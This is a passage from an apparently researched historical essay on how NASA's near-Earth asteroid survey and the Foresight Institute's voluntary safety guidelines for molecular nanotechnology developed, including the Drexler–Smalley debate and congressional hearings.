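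He also thought the technology was practically inevitable, because every step toward assemblers would pay for itself in better drugs, materials or computers, and any country that stopped would let another take the lead. In *Unbounding the Future*, which the Foresight Institute keeps on its website, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit developed this argument through four stories about the future.

In the first story, everyone rushes ahead until a military research group builds a replicator that eats everything. The authors considered this absurd, partly because people had already published warnings. In the second, frightened democracies outlaw the technology. Open research stops, governments start secret programs because they cannot be sure that others have not, and extremists work underground until one of these projects causes a disaster. The third story is an arms race among Japan, Europe and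 the United States. In the last, which the authors plainly preferred, the democracies cooperate, publish their research and use export controls left over from the Cold War to keep the critical parts from dictators.

The case against a ban is that the work would be easy to hide. Nuclear weapons spread to several countries even though they require large quantities of exotic material. Molecular machines would require only chemistry and precise positioning. The world had many thousands of capable chemists, some of whom made illegal drugs. A high-school student had already built a scanning tunneling microscope, which can image single atoms, for a science fair.

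This is a reasonable argument against a late ban, since the laws in the story arrive only after researchers have built primitive assemblers and published the methods. It barely applies to a ban adopted decades earlier, when the remaining work might still have required large, visible laboratories. The authors would have replied that no legislature bans something so remote, and that the early steps are ordinary chemistry and medicine, which nobody wants to stop.

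They supported some government action, calling for broad international cooperation and regulation to prevent abuse, especially the building of weapons. But most of the decisions they described would arise only after the first assembler was built. Until then, Foresight had much to explain to legislators but no concrete request comparable to the six telescopes that asteroid-impact campaigners wanted.

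*Engines* did include some ideas about designing safer replicators. Drexler observed that rabbits depend on vitamins they cannot make, and that a machine dependent on prefabricated parts would likewise be on "a firm leash". Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

### The chemists object

For several years, people discussed the consequences of nanotechnology more than whether it would work. As a student at MIT, the science journalist Simson Garfinkel came across a study group that handed out drawings of molecular gears and bearings. Its members were computer scientists, and they assumed that if these designs failed, others would succeed. Garfinkel showed the drawings to chemists, and many of them laughed, as he recounts in *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), a debate with Drexler in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

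Robert Silby, a chemistry professor at MIT, complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, when they vibrate and bend. Garfinkel added that a robot arm might easily pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to nearly anything, but that releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. The arm would also be unable to see molecules, because visible light has a wavelength far larger than a molecule and a machine that tried to emit X-rays would break apart. Cells avoid the problem by letting molecules bump into each other at random until the right ones meet, but Drexler wanted to escape that imprecision.

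Drexler had answers to most of these objections. All machines bend and vibrate, he said, and he had calculated the effect of heat on his designs. The arms in his designs would usually work with small groups of atoms, using specialized tools with a standard handle. They would not need vision, because a conveyor would deliver their parts in a known position, as in a car factory. Enzyme-like devices would load the conveyor with molecules from the surrounding liquid, so the random bumping would happen only at that first stage.

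The sharpest exchange concerned a ring of four carbon atoms in one of Drexler's designs for a mechanical computer. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, had told Garfinkel that some of the structures could not exist. Drexler replied that such rings break down because they react with one another, and that a machine would hold them apart. He called Danheiser, who agreed, according to Drexler.

Garfinkel's broader complaint was harder to answer. He doubted that a limited set of tools could build almost anything, because in biology nearly every molecular fragment has its own specially shaped tool. He also pointed out that nobody can prove a thing impossible when its inventor is free to draw another version. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate in organic chemistry at MIT, said that in his field a prediction without experimental results was not publishable. Drexler called his own work exploratory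 engineering and compared it to the British Interplanetary Society's 1930s studies of a flight to the Moon. The comparison is partly fair, but readers in 1990 could not tell whether assemblers were more like the Moon flight or one of the many schemes that were never built.

Drexler gave his full answer in 1992 in *Nanosystems*, a technical book with chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, energy dissipation, and the use of machines to guide chemical reactions. He proposed devices that would place reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometer, more than a million times a second, and a factory made of such devices that could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. The book gave critics calculations to check, but Open Philanthropy later found no scientific consensus on whether such manufacturing was feasible.

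*Nanosystems* also changed the danger Drexler described. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) explained that his further work had shown tiny self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that a desktop factory would do the job better. Such a factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could still grow quickly, but the design didn't need machines that moved around freely and consumed plants. By then, however, science fiction and films had taken up the older picture, and Drexler thought it did him lasting harm. Researchers who made coatings and fine particles did not want the public to associate their work with machines that devoured living things, and they blamed him when it did. The chemist Richard Smalley's public dispute with him in 2003 was partly about the same image.

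### The Senate hearing and the reports that followed

On June 26, 1992, Drexler testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space, chaired by Senator Al Gore of Tennessee. The hearing, on new technologies for a sustainable world, gave Drexler a chance to present molecular manufacturing as a clean replacement for polluting industry. It was concerned mainly with benefits, whereas the astronomers had come to Congress with a danger and a plan for reducing it.

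Neither a request for a safety study nor a program followed the hearing. About two weeks after it, Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate. Gore left the Senate to become vice president the next January, which gave Foresight a sympathetic acquaintance in high office.

Official interest grew over the next few years, but in a different direction. The RAND Corporation, the National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department issued papers recommending a more unified approach to nanotechnology research. Smith, who had served on the Defense Department's task force, says their main concern was efficiency, because too many agencies were paying for scattered projects. By then, governments and other institutions worldwide were spending more than $1 billion a year on nanotechnology, broadly defined. Drexler's standing was uncertain. A National Academy panel on self-assembling materials cited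 many of Smith's sources but not Drexler, and in 1996 the reporter Gary Stix disparaged the whole field in *Scientific American*.

Smith found that in April 1998 the United States still had no formal nanotechnology policy and no unclassified effort to monitor the field for risks. He worried about runaway assemblers, and at least as much about weapons that could build themselves. He suggested controlling such dangers with precautions modeled on those that biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Foresight's drafters took up the same precedent at their workshop ten months later.

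## 1993–2026: From a survey plan to a government program

When Drexler testified before Gore's subcommittee in June 1992, the astronomers had already given Congress a plan, with cost estimates, for finding the large asteroids. NASA took another six years to commit to the search, and nobody built the network of six telescopes the astronomers had proposed.

### A plan without money

The House space subcommittee heard the plan on March 24, 1993. In his opening statement, which Morrison later reproduced, George Brown said the work then beginning could be "one of the most important things that mankind has ever done", and urged every industrialized nation to join in. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled very little recognition or support outside Brown's science committee. That was a serious handicap, because the committee could direct the agency's work, but other committees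 set NASA's budget.

Five years later, Chapman told Congress that "the report was filed, but little was done" (*The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, 1998). In the mid-1990s NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches. At that rate, according to NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, astronomers would find about a quarter of the large objects in ten years and would not reach 90 percent until the middle of the 21st century.

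### A comet hits Jupiter

In July 1994, fragments of Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet that Shoemaker had helped discover, crashed into Jupiter. They released energy equal to millions of megatons of TNT and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth. The same month, the House science committee, which had asked in 1990 how one might search for asteroids, approved a new instruction to NASA. Within ten years, NASA was to catalog, "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid more than 1 kilometer across whose orbit crosses the Earth's. It was also to submit a plan and a five-year budget by February 1, 1995. In August, NASA put Shoemaker in charge of writing the plan and budget.

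His group reported in June 1995, four months late. It kept the aim of the 1992 plan but lowered the cost, because detectors developed with Air Force money were now sensitive enough for fewer and smaller telescopes to do the job. The group wanted two dedicated telescopes with mirrors of about 2 meters, one of them already under construction, and one or two existing 1-meter telescopes. The plan would cost NASA $24 million over five years and $3.5 million a year afterwards, or about $60 million over 15 years. By the 1992 figures, NASA's share would have been up to about $90 million over the same period.

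The new plan was also faster. NASA alone would find 60–70 percent of the large objects in ten years and more than 90 percent in fifteen. With help from the Air Force and other countries, it might reach 90 percent in ten. The group included Canavan of Los Alamos and a representative of Air Force Space Command, so people from both sides of the dispute over nuclear defenses were now working on the same plan.

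The comet sped up the request, but funding did not follow quickly. In May 1998, almost four years after the collision, Chapman told the House that the survey had not begun. Astronomers had found 245 of an estimated 2,000 large asteroids, and at that pace they would need nearly a century to find 90 percent of them. Spacewatch got only about a quarter of its funding from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. Australia had ended the program that tracked asteroids from the southern hemisphere.

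### NASA's promise of 1998

Chapman was speaking at a hearing on May 21, 1998, while *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet heading for Earth, was in theaters. Carl Pilcher, testifying for NASA, said the agency was committed to cataloging 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometer within a decade. According to *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo on the hearing, he also said that NASA had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year. NASA would follow all of Shoemaker's recommendations except the dedicated 2-meter telescope, because it thought upgrades to existing telescopes would be enough. Canavan thought the budget was still a third to a half too low.

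The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, complained that NASA could find $50 million for Vice President Gore's project to transmit pictures of the Earth, but not a few million to look for asteroids. His support mattered because Brown's Democrats had lost the House in the 1994 elections, and the cause might have disappeared with the change of party if Brown had been its only champion.

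Later accounts disagree about who set the Spaceguard goal. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by the NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast, says that Congress directed NASA to pursue it in 1998. Morrison's 2002 testimony attributes it to a 1995 mandate from the House committee. The memo is better evidence because someone at NASA wrote it at the time, and it describes the agency announcing its own objective. The committee's 1994 language was an amendment to the House version of a bill. The goal therefore looks more like a public promise made under pressure than a legal duty, and the National Research Council's phrase "congressional mandate" probably overstates it.

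### Secondhand telescopes

Searching for asteroids requires a wide view of the sky. Most big observatory telescopes magnify a tiny patch, so they are nearly useless for the job. The Air Force also needed a wide view, to track satellites, and it had 1-meter telescopes built for that purpose, some of them in storage.

The most productive of the new searches was LINEAR, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran with two telescopes of this size near Socorro, New Mexico. According to Landis and colleagues, it covered nearly 9,000 square degrees of sky a month, 50% more than the 1992 plan had proposed, and returned to each area five times a night at 15-minute intervals. Within months of starting, it was discovering nearly twice as many potentially hazardous asteroids as all the other programs combined. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) borrowed an Air Force telescope on Maui for six nights a month.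 Lowell Observatory in Arizona put a new electronic detector on a 0.6-meter telescope that had belonged to Ohio Wesleyan University.

Chapman doubted this would be enough. In June he sent the subcommittee an action plan, *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998). In it he called for either a new 2-meter telescope or about six of the Air Force's telescopes, and warned that NASA's budget did not seem to cover tracking asteroids after they were discovered. He also wanted Congress to fund the survey as a separate project so it would not compete with other research.

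### The false alarm of March 1998

A larger search was bound to find asteroids with uncertain orbits, and astronomers had just handled one such case badly. On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden, the head of the Minor Planet Center, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in October 2028 and had a small chance of hitting the Earth. The story led the evening news. The next day, JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) put the chance of an impact at zero and the expected distance at about 600,000 miles.

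The public heard that newly found photographs from 1990 had ruled out a collision in 2028. Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, argued that the warning had never had a basis, because observations available by late December already ruled out that collision. Marsden routinely held incoming data for a month, and he had not checked his result with colleagues at other institutions. Once he released the data, astronomers in Pasadena and Helsinki showed within hours that the asteroid would miss.

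Marsden (1999) replied in *1997 XF11* that his announcement had prompted the search for the 1990 images, and that a later impact had been possible. The asteroid took 1.73 years to circle the Sun. In 2028 the Earth's gravity would change that to anything from 1.53 to 1.99 years, depending on how close the asteroid came. If the new period were 12/7 years, the asteroid would complete seven orbits in twelve years and meet the Earth again in October 2040. Marsden estimated that, on the data available in March, the chance of a collision on such a return could have been almost 1 in 100,000.

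He was right that a safe pass in 2028 would not have ruled out a later collision, but his announcement was about a collision in 2028, which the data excluded. Even his figure for the later years was only a tenth of the risk from undiscovered asteroids of that size, which Chapman put at 1 in 10,000 for the years before 2028.

Chapman wanted other astronomers to check warnings before the public heard them. He also wanted a common scale for describing them, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, and Richard Binzel of MIT had already devised a preliminary one. Astronomers adopted a version of it at a conference in Turin in 1999 and named it the Torino scale. It runs from 0, for no hazard, to 10, for a collision that is certain to happen and would cause a global catastrophe. The rating depends on both the chance of an impact and its energy, so a small asteroid with a fairly high chance of hitting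 can rank below a large one with a lower chance.

A risk scale helps little when there is no time to calculate the risk. In January 2004, a few poor observations of a newly found object suggested that it might hit Earth within days. According to Astronomy's *Avoiding impacts* (2004), the alarm lasted about ten hours and ended when an amateur astronomer looked where the object would have been if it were on course to hit Earth and saw nothing. A month later, astronomers were still discussing how high a risk had to be before they told anyone outside their field.

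### Ninety percent, two years late

The House returned to the subject at a hearing on October 3, 2002. Weiler (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, testified for NASA that astronomers had found 619 large objects and were finding about 100 more each year. Morrison testified that the search was more than half complete.

| Date | Large objects found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
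| June 1995 | about 140 | 2,000 | 7 percent |
| May 1998 | 245 | 2,000 | 12 percent |
| October 2002 | 619 | 900–1,300 | 48–69 percent |

Some of this progress came from a lower estimate of the total number of large asteroids. Under the earlier estimate of 2,000, the 619 found would have been only 31 percent. The new estimate, based on the astronomers' recent observations, also meant that the risk had been lower than previously thought.

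NASA reached 90 percent at the end of 2010, two years after the deadline, and *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing* later put the share at 95 percent. None of the objects found was on a collision course. The search was also cheap. Congress provided $3.5 million in each of the fiscal years 2001 and 2002, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), and NASA budgeted $4.1 million a year from 2006. At those rates, NASA spent roughly $50 million from 1998 to 2010, not counting Air Force contributions. That is close to what Shoemaker's group had requested for the same length of time.

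### A legal deadline for smaller asteroids

The 2002 hearing also considered what to do next. Three asteroids had made close passes that year, and astronomers had noticed two of them only after they went by. Morrison put a person's yearly risk of dying at about 1 in a million from large asteroids and 1 in 10 million from smaller ones. Finding 90 percent of the large ones would reduce the first figure to 1 in 10 million, so the smaller asteroids would then matter about as much. But he was cautious about searching for them and told Congress to weigh the cost against that of other natural hazards. In 2004 he estimated that extending the search to asteroids of about 100 meters would cost another $400 million.

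In September 2003, a NASA team recommended a cutoff of 140 meters, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report* (2003). Rohrabacher sponsored the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, whose namesake had died in 1999, and President George W. Bush signed it in December 2005. Unlike the 1998 promise, the act was legally binding. It ordered NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more within 15 years, and to send Congress a recommended program and a budget within one year.

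NASA's 2007 report offered alternatives but no recommendation or budget. NASA explained that "due to current budget constraints, NASA cannot initiate a new program at this time." In *Testimony of Russell Schweickart, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*, Schweickart (2007) accused the agency of defying Congress. He also blamed Congress for ordering the work without specifying funding.

The deadline passed at the end of 2020. In January 2023, Landis and colleagues reported that more than 60 percent of these objects were still undiscovered. The law had achieved less for the smaller asteroids than an agency's promise had for the large ones, probably mainly because smaller asteroids are fainter. An asteroid 140 meters across reflects only about a fiftieth as much sunlight as one a kilometer across with the same surface, so old telescopes with new detectors could complete the survey of large asteroids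 but not the survey of smaller ones.

### The B612 Foundation

Russell Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, chaired the B612 Foundation, a private group that astronauts, astronomers and engineers had founded in 2002. They thought NASA had become absorbed in counting asteroids and that nobody was responsible for stopping one. They aimed to change the orbit of an asteroid in a controlled way by 2015. They disagreed with the astronomers who had said at Erice in 1993 that building and testing could wait for a specific threat. B612 agreed with Teller about practicing on a harmless asteroid, but preferred methods without nuclear explosives.

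The group first proposed a spacecraft that would attach itself to an asteroid and push. Changing the asteroid's speed by half an inch per second would be enough if the change had ten years to take effect. But many asteroids seem to be loose piles of rubble, which might not hold a cable or a claw. At a conference in February 2004, the astronaut Ed Lu suggested instead that a 20-ton spacecraft could hover 10 to 20 yards above the surface and use its own slight gravity to pull the asteroid off course.

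Schweickart's disagreement with NASA in 2007 was partly about which asteroids to plan for. The agency had found nuclear explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives. He replied that NASA had tested its methods on rare, very large objects, and that other methods could deflect more than 99 percent of the asteroids likely to require it. NASA was measuring the strength of the push, but Schweickart also wanted precision, because a push of uncertain size might send the asteroid past the Earth and onto a path that brought it back a few years later, as in Marsden's calculation for 1997 XF11. He did not rule out nuclear explosives for extreme cases. Pushing an asteroid slowly also creates a political problem, because the predicted point of impact moves across the map. If the mission failed halfway, the asteroid might hit a country that was safe at the start.

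In the same testimony, he favored an infrared telescope in an orbit like that of Venus. In 2012 B612 announced plans for such a telescope, Sentinel, which would cost about $450 million and be paid for by donors. Private donations had kept Spacewatch going, but they fell far short of Sentinel's cost. NASA ended its agreement to assist the project in 2015, and the foundation eventually gave up the telescope and turned to software that finds asteroids in existing images.

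### Planetary defense in 2026

Schweickart had told Congress that the crucial missing element was an agency with explicit responsibility. In January 2016, NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, whose duties included issuing warnings and leading the government's planning for an impact.

In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. The test showed that a collision can measurably change an asteroid's path, as Ahrens and Harris had calculated thirty years earlier for bodies of about that size. It came seven years after B612's target date and used the strong but imprecise kind of push that Schweickart had wanted to supplement with a gentler one.

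The warning system had its first serious trial in 2025. On January 27, the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent. Two days later, an international network of astronomers sent a formal warning to the United Nations space office, in the first use of a procedure more than a decade old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The asteroid reached 3 on the Torino scale, and its chance of hitting the Earth peaked at more than 3 percent. Parolari (2026) reports in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* that its chance of hitting the Moon later reached 4.3 percent.

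Such rising odds are normal and do not mean that an asteroid has changed course. Suppose its possible positions on the day it might hit, all equally likely, form a line 100 Earth widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of an impact is then 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to zero. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia 2026) reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or Moon for at least a century. This alarm lasted much longer than the one in 1998, but astronomers handled it better because they had an agreed threshold for giving a warning and knew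 whom to send it to.

2024 YR4 is about 60 meters across, too small to count toward the target in the Brown Act. To meet that target, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope with a half-meter mirror that will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones as easily as bright ones. It will operate between the Earth and the Sun, where it can find asteroids whose orbits make them hard to see from the ground. NASA rejected an earlier version in a competition among scientific missions but later revived it as a planetary defense project. In December 2022 the agency approved the telescope at a cost of about $1.2 billion, more than twenty times what it had spent on finding the large asteroids, and committed to launching it by June 2028.

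In late October 2026, engineers were still building the spacecraft and had just readied its sunshade, according to NASA (2026). Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* reports that Amy Mainzer, who leads the mission, told a House hearing that it should reach the 90 percent goal in 10 to 12 years. If it launches in 2028, it would reach the goal between 2038 and 2040, nearly two decades after the legal deadline.

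## 1999–2006: The Foresight Guidelines and federal nanotechnology policy

In February 1999, nine months after NASA promised to find the large near-Earth asteroids, the Foresight Institute began writing safety guidelines for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. It hoped researchers would adopt the guidelines voluntarily and lawmakers might later build on them. Over the next seven years, it revised them several times, while the US government committed billions of dollars to a different kind of nanotechnology.

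### The Monterey workshop

Twelve people met for a workshop in Monterey, California, on February 19–21, 1999. Foresight sponsored it with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nonprofit that had supported the writing of *Nanosystems*. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Neil Jacobstein, who later led most of the revisions. Ralph Merkle, who had helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s, also attended, which may be why encryption is so prominent in the rules. According to the Foresight Institute, the group wanted research funders to endorse the rules and researchers to learn about the risks. It also hoped to produce something that would eventually be useful to policymakers.

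The participants planned to circulate the draft among Foresight's members before putting it online. Merkle attached a copy to his testimony before Congress in June 1999, so legislators had it a year before the public. According to a later edition of the guidelines, the group was still debating whether the draft was ready when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of self-replicating technology in April 2000. In May, Joy accepted an invitation to discuss the draft. Foresight released version 3.7, the first public version, on June 14, 2000.

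That version opens with the drafters' assumptions. They expected molecular nanotechnology to be so beneficial that safety rules should not prevent its development, and they thought self-regulation could work because it had worked for recombinant DNA. Eight general principles follow, mostly about the duties of developers and governments. Seven development principles set limits on self-replicating machines, and six design rules describe how to build those limits into hardware.

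### How the technical rules work

The most important rule was that an artificial replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A machine built to this rule could not cause gray goo, because it would stop multiplying once it left its tank.

The drafters suggested two main ways to achieve this. The first was to make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that they could not feed themselves in the wild as bacteria do. Drexler had outlined this idea in *Engines of Creation*. The second was to broadcast instructions to the replicators from outside instead of storing them internally, as bacteria do in their DNA, so that switching off the transmitter would halt every machine at once. As further precautions, engineers could route control signals through the whole device, so that a broken-off piece would not work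 by itself, and program each machine to shut down on a set date.

Evolution could defeat these safeguards. If replicators made billions of copies, errors would occasionally enter the blueprint. Most errors would ruin the machine, but one might let it use a natural substance in place of its vitamin. That machine would keep multiplying after the others ran out of the vitamin, and its copies would inherit the change. The Foresight Guidelines therefore discouraged evolution in manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories, and called for any copied information to be free of errors.

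Since no copying process is perfect, they also wanted any replicator that carried its own blueprint to store it in encrypted form, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole text. An error in an ordinary blueprint might change one part and leave a working machine. An error in the encrypted version would produce a random string of symbols when the machine decoded it. Even a blueprint of only 1,000 bits, far shorter than any realistic one, has 2^1,000 possible versions, or about 10^301. If as many as 10^24 of those happened to describe working machines, the chance of hitting one at random would be

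10^24 / 10^301 = 10^−277

A copying error would therefore end a machine's line of descent instead of altering it. The encryption protects only against accidents, because anyone with the key could decode the blueprint, change it and encrypt it again.

The drafters separately recommended encrypting the instructions sent to machines, to discourage theft and irresponsible copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that this idea interested the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wondered whether living cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses that hijack their genes. He thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious" but noted that the drafters could relax them later.

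Nobody could test the safeguards on a real replicator. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, a talk at Foresight's ninth conference, Jacobstein still treated it as an open question whether the drafters were justified in calling such machines feasible.

### Compliance without a law

The Foresight Guidelines relied on financial incentives and access to technology to persuade developers to comply. Insurers could give discounts to organizations that certified their compliance, an idea that grew out of Joy's suggestion in May 2000 that developers should have to carry insurance. Owners of advanced tools would, where possible, share them only with people who had agreed to the rules. Companies and governments that refused would find it harder to get patents, technology and customers. Most finished products would remain unrestricted, since something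 like a chair is an ordinary object even if molecular machines made it.

Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, was the first to endorse the guidelines. According to the Foresight Institute, its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to make anyone they paid for advanced work pledge to follow the guidelines. The endorsement was not very independent, because two of his senior scientists had helped write them.

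Incentives like these require an industry, and in 2000 there were no molecular manufacturers to insure and no advanced tools to withhold. The rules on recombinant DNA were also a weaker precedent than the drafters suggested, because they were compulsory for laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health, and private companies chose to follow a system that already existed. Lewis (2009), who maintained Foresight's website, pointed out that biologists in 1975 had a working technique and needed to show that they could use it safely, whereas no nanotechnology work in the decade after the guidelines appeared was held up by a lack of rules about escaped replicators.

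The campaign for endorsements did not go well. In the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult."

### From free-roaming replicators to fixed factories

Drexler had concluded by 1992 that a factory would be a better way to manufacture than a swarm of independent machines. Chris Phoenix and Drexler (2004) made the safety case for factories in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. A machine that copies itself in the wild has to carry its own instructions and production equipment and find its own materials and energy. These requirements make it bigger and slower without helping a manufacturer. In a factory, thousands of specialized tools can share one source of power and instructions, and conveyors can bring them materials.

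Such a factory would join small parts into larger ones in stages. If each stage doubled the size of the parts, thirty stages would take them from a nanometer to about a meter, because 2^30 is roughly a billion. The Foresight Institute said a tool removed from the factory would be as harmless as an unplugged light bulb. Phoenix and Drexler argued that governments could therefore prohibit dangerous replicators without giving up the benefits of the technology. They worried more about an arms race, because weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding.

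In 2004 Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as three scorecards, for professionals, industry and government, with up to five points for each item. He took the format from corporate quality programs. Users graded themselves, so a high score was weak evidence that they followed the guidelines, but the new version was more specific about what they should do.

| | Version 3.7 (June 2000) | Version 4 (2004) | Draft version 6 (April 2006) |
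|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Principles and design rules | Three self-graded scorecards | Scorecards with a longer discussion |
| Self-replicating machines | Must not be able to replicate in nature | Manufacturing should use none; other uses only in approved, controlled settings | No autonomous replicators; tightly controlled dependent ones might have special uses |
| Deliberate abuse | Legal penalties and loss of access to technology | Adds research on monitoring and defense | Expects determined attackers to evade most rules; proposes an "immune system" |

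The 2006 draft is less strict about replication than the 2004 version in one respect. It defines an autonomous replicator as a machine that contains both the equipment and the instructions to copy itself. Jacobstein ruled out autonomous replicators for manufacturing, but thought replicators that depend on outside control might be useful in medicine or environmental monitoring.

As Lewis recounts, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt complained in 2006 that nearly half of the rules dealt with self-replication, although their authors considered it unnecessary for manufacturing. She preferred a treaty organization with exclusive worldwide rights to produce replicators. Foresight had a reason to keep the rules, since someone might build a replicator even if no manufacturer needed one, though such a person would be the least likely to obey them.

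### A builder who ignores the rules

A voluntary code will not stop someone who wants a weapon. The drafters had used almost the same argument against a ban. They said that even a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it.

They answered that a ban would also stop everyone else from developing defenses. If honest developers kept working, they would probably stay ahead of the cheats and could build machines to stop a dangerous replicator. The 2004 version compares the problem to computer viruses, which society controls imperfectly through education, law, safer software and programs that detect attacks. Freitas and Merkle also wanted national and international law to prohibit unsafe replicators. They expected every defense against harmful bacteria and viruses to have a mechanical counterpart that worked at least as well.

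By 2006 Jacobstein accepted that a skilled and determined enemy could get around most rules. He proposed an "immune system" that would detect hostile replicators and disable them, but warned that an attacker might turn it against the things it protected, as in autoimmune disease. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought such a system would itself have to replicate, an ability the rules were meant to restrict.

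Jacobstein wrote that governments had begun violating the treaty against biological weapons almost as soon as they signed it. Controls on nuclear weapons had partly worked, he wrote, but they were helped by a scarcity of materials that would not apply to molecular machines. Foresight's case therefore depended on defenders staying ahead, and nobody could know whether they would. Yudkowsky similarly argued that nobody could enforce such rules for AI.

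### Clinton's initiative and Joy's warning

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, five months before Foresight published its rules. He asked Congress for almost $500 million for its first year, nearly twice what agencies were already spending. Clinton talked about stronger materials, denser data storage and earlier detection of cancer. The initiative covered research on structures up to about 100 nanometers across, and Jacobstein noted that most of chemistry would qualify if judged by size alone. Thousands of scientists could therefore apply for the money without believing that assemblers were possible.

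Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, describes nanotechnology as a loose alliance of chemists, physicists, biologists and engineers who struggled to agree on a definition. Drexler had come to the field as a futurist, a protégé of the space-colony advocate Gerard O'Neill and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Mody observes that physicists and chemists mostly work on what they can test with present instruments, while Drexler and his followers worked as much on future machines that existed only in simulations.

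Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He had also spoken at Foresight's first conference, in 1989. His essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might give small groups or individuals destructive power similar to that of nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and the resources of a state. He added that the products of these technologies might be able to copy themselves. He thought the only realistic answer was to relinquish the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

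Foresight shared much of Joy's fear but thought a ban would drive the work underground. The essay came at a bad time for scientists in the federal program, who were just then asking the public to pay for their work. In November 2002, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of predatory microscopic robots, brought the idea more attention.

### Drexler and Smalley

The most prominent scientific attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. He argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms too. To control a chemical reaction, the machine would have to guide about a dozen atoms at once, and that many fingers would not fit in the space. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers, an objection Garfinkel had raised in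 1990.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange that December. He said he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without them, so the objection could not rule out molecular assembly in general.

Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would need something like enzymes, and therefore water. It could then make the kinds of things that organisms make, but not steel or a silicon crystal. He overstated the need for water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. Drexler's machines would in any case build without water or enzymes, by pressing reactive molecules together. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together is rarely enough, because their surroundings also have to guide the atoms through the reaction.

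Experiments had supported a small part of Drexler's case. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to attach a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom, which showed that positioning molecules could produce a chosen bond. But they made one bond at a time on a very cold metal surface, so their work gave little evidence about whether a factory could reliably make trillions of different bonds. Smalley had the better argument about how much remained unproven, though he had not shown that assemblers were impossible.

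Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children. He had read essays by schoolchildren who thought self-replicating robots were a real possibility, and he worried that such fears would turn young people against the field.

### Superhuman intelligence at a House hearing

On April 9, 2003, the House Science Committee, whose members had earlier pressed NASA to look for asteroids, held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. The committee published the transcript in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, said he did not share the fear of gray goo but worried that the debate over nanotechnology might itself come to resemble gray goo.

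Peterson told the committee that Foresight had drafted safety rules that were ready for criticism. Her one request for the bill under discussion was a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their evidence to unbiased physicists. She said nobody could fund the technology properly or study its consequences seriously until someone settled whether it was feasible.

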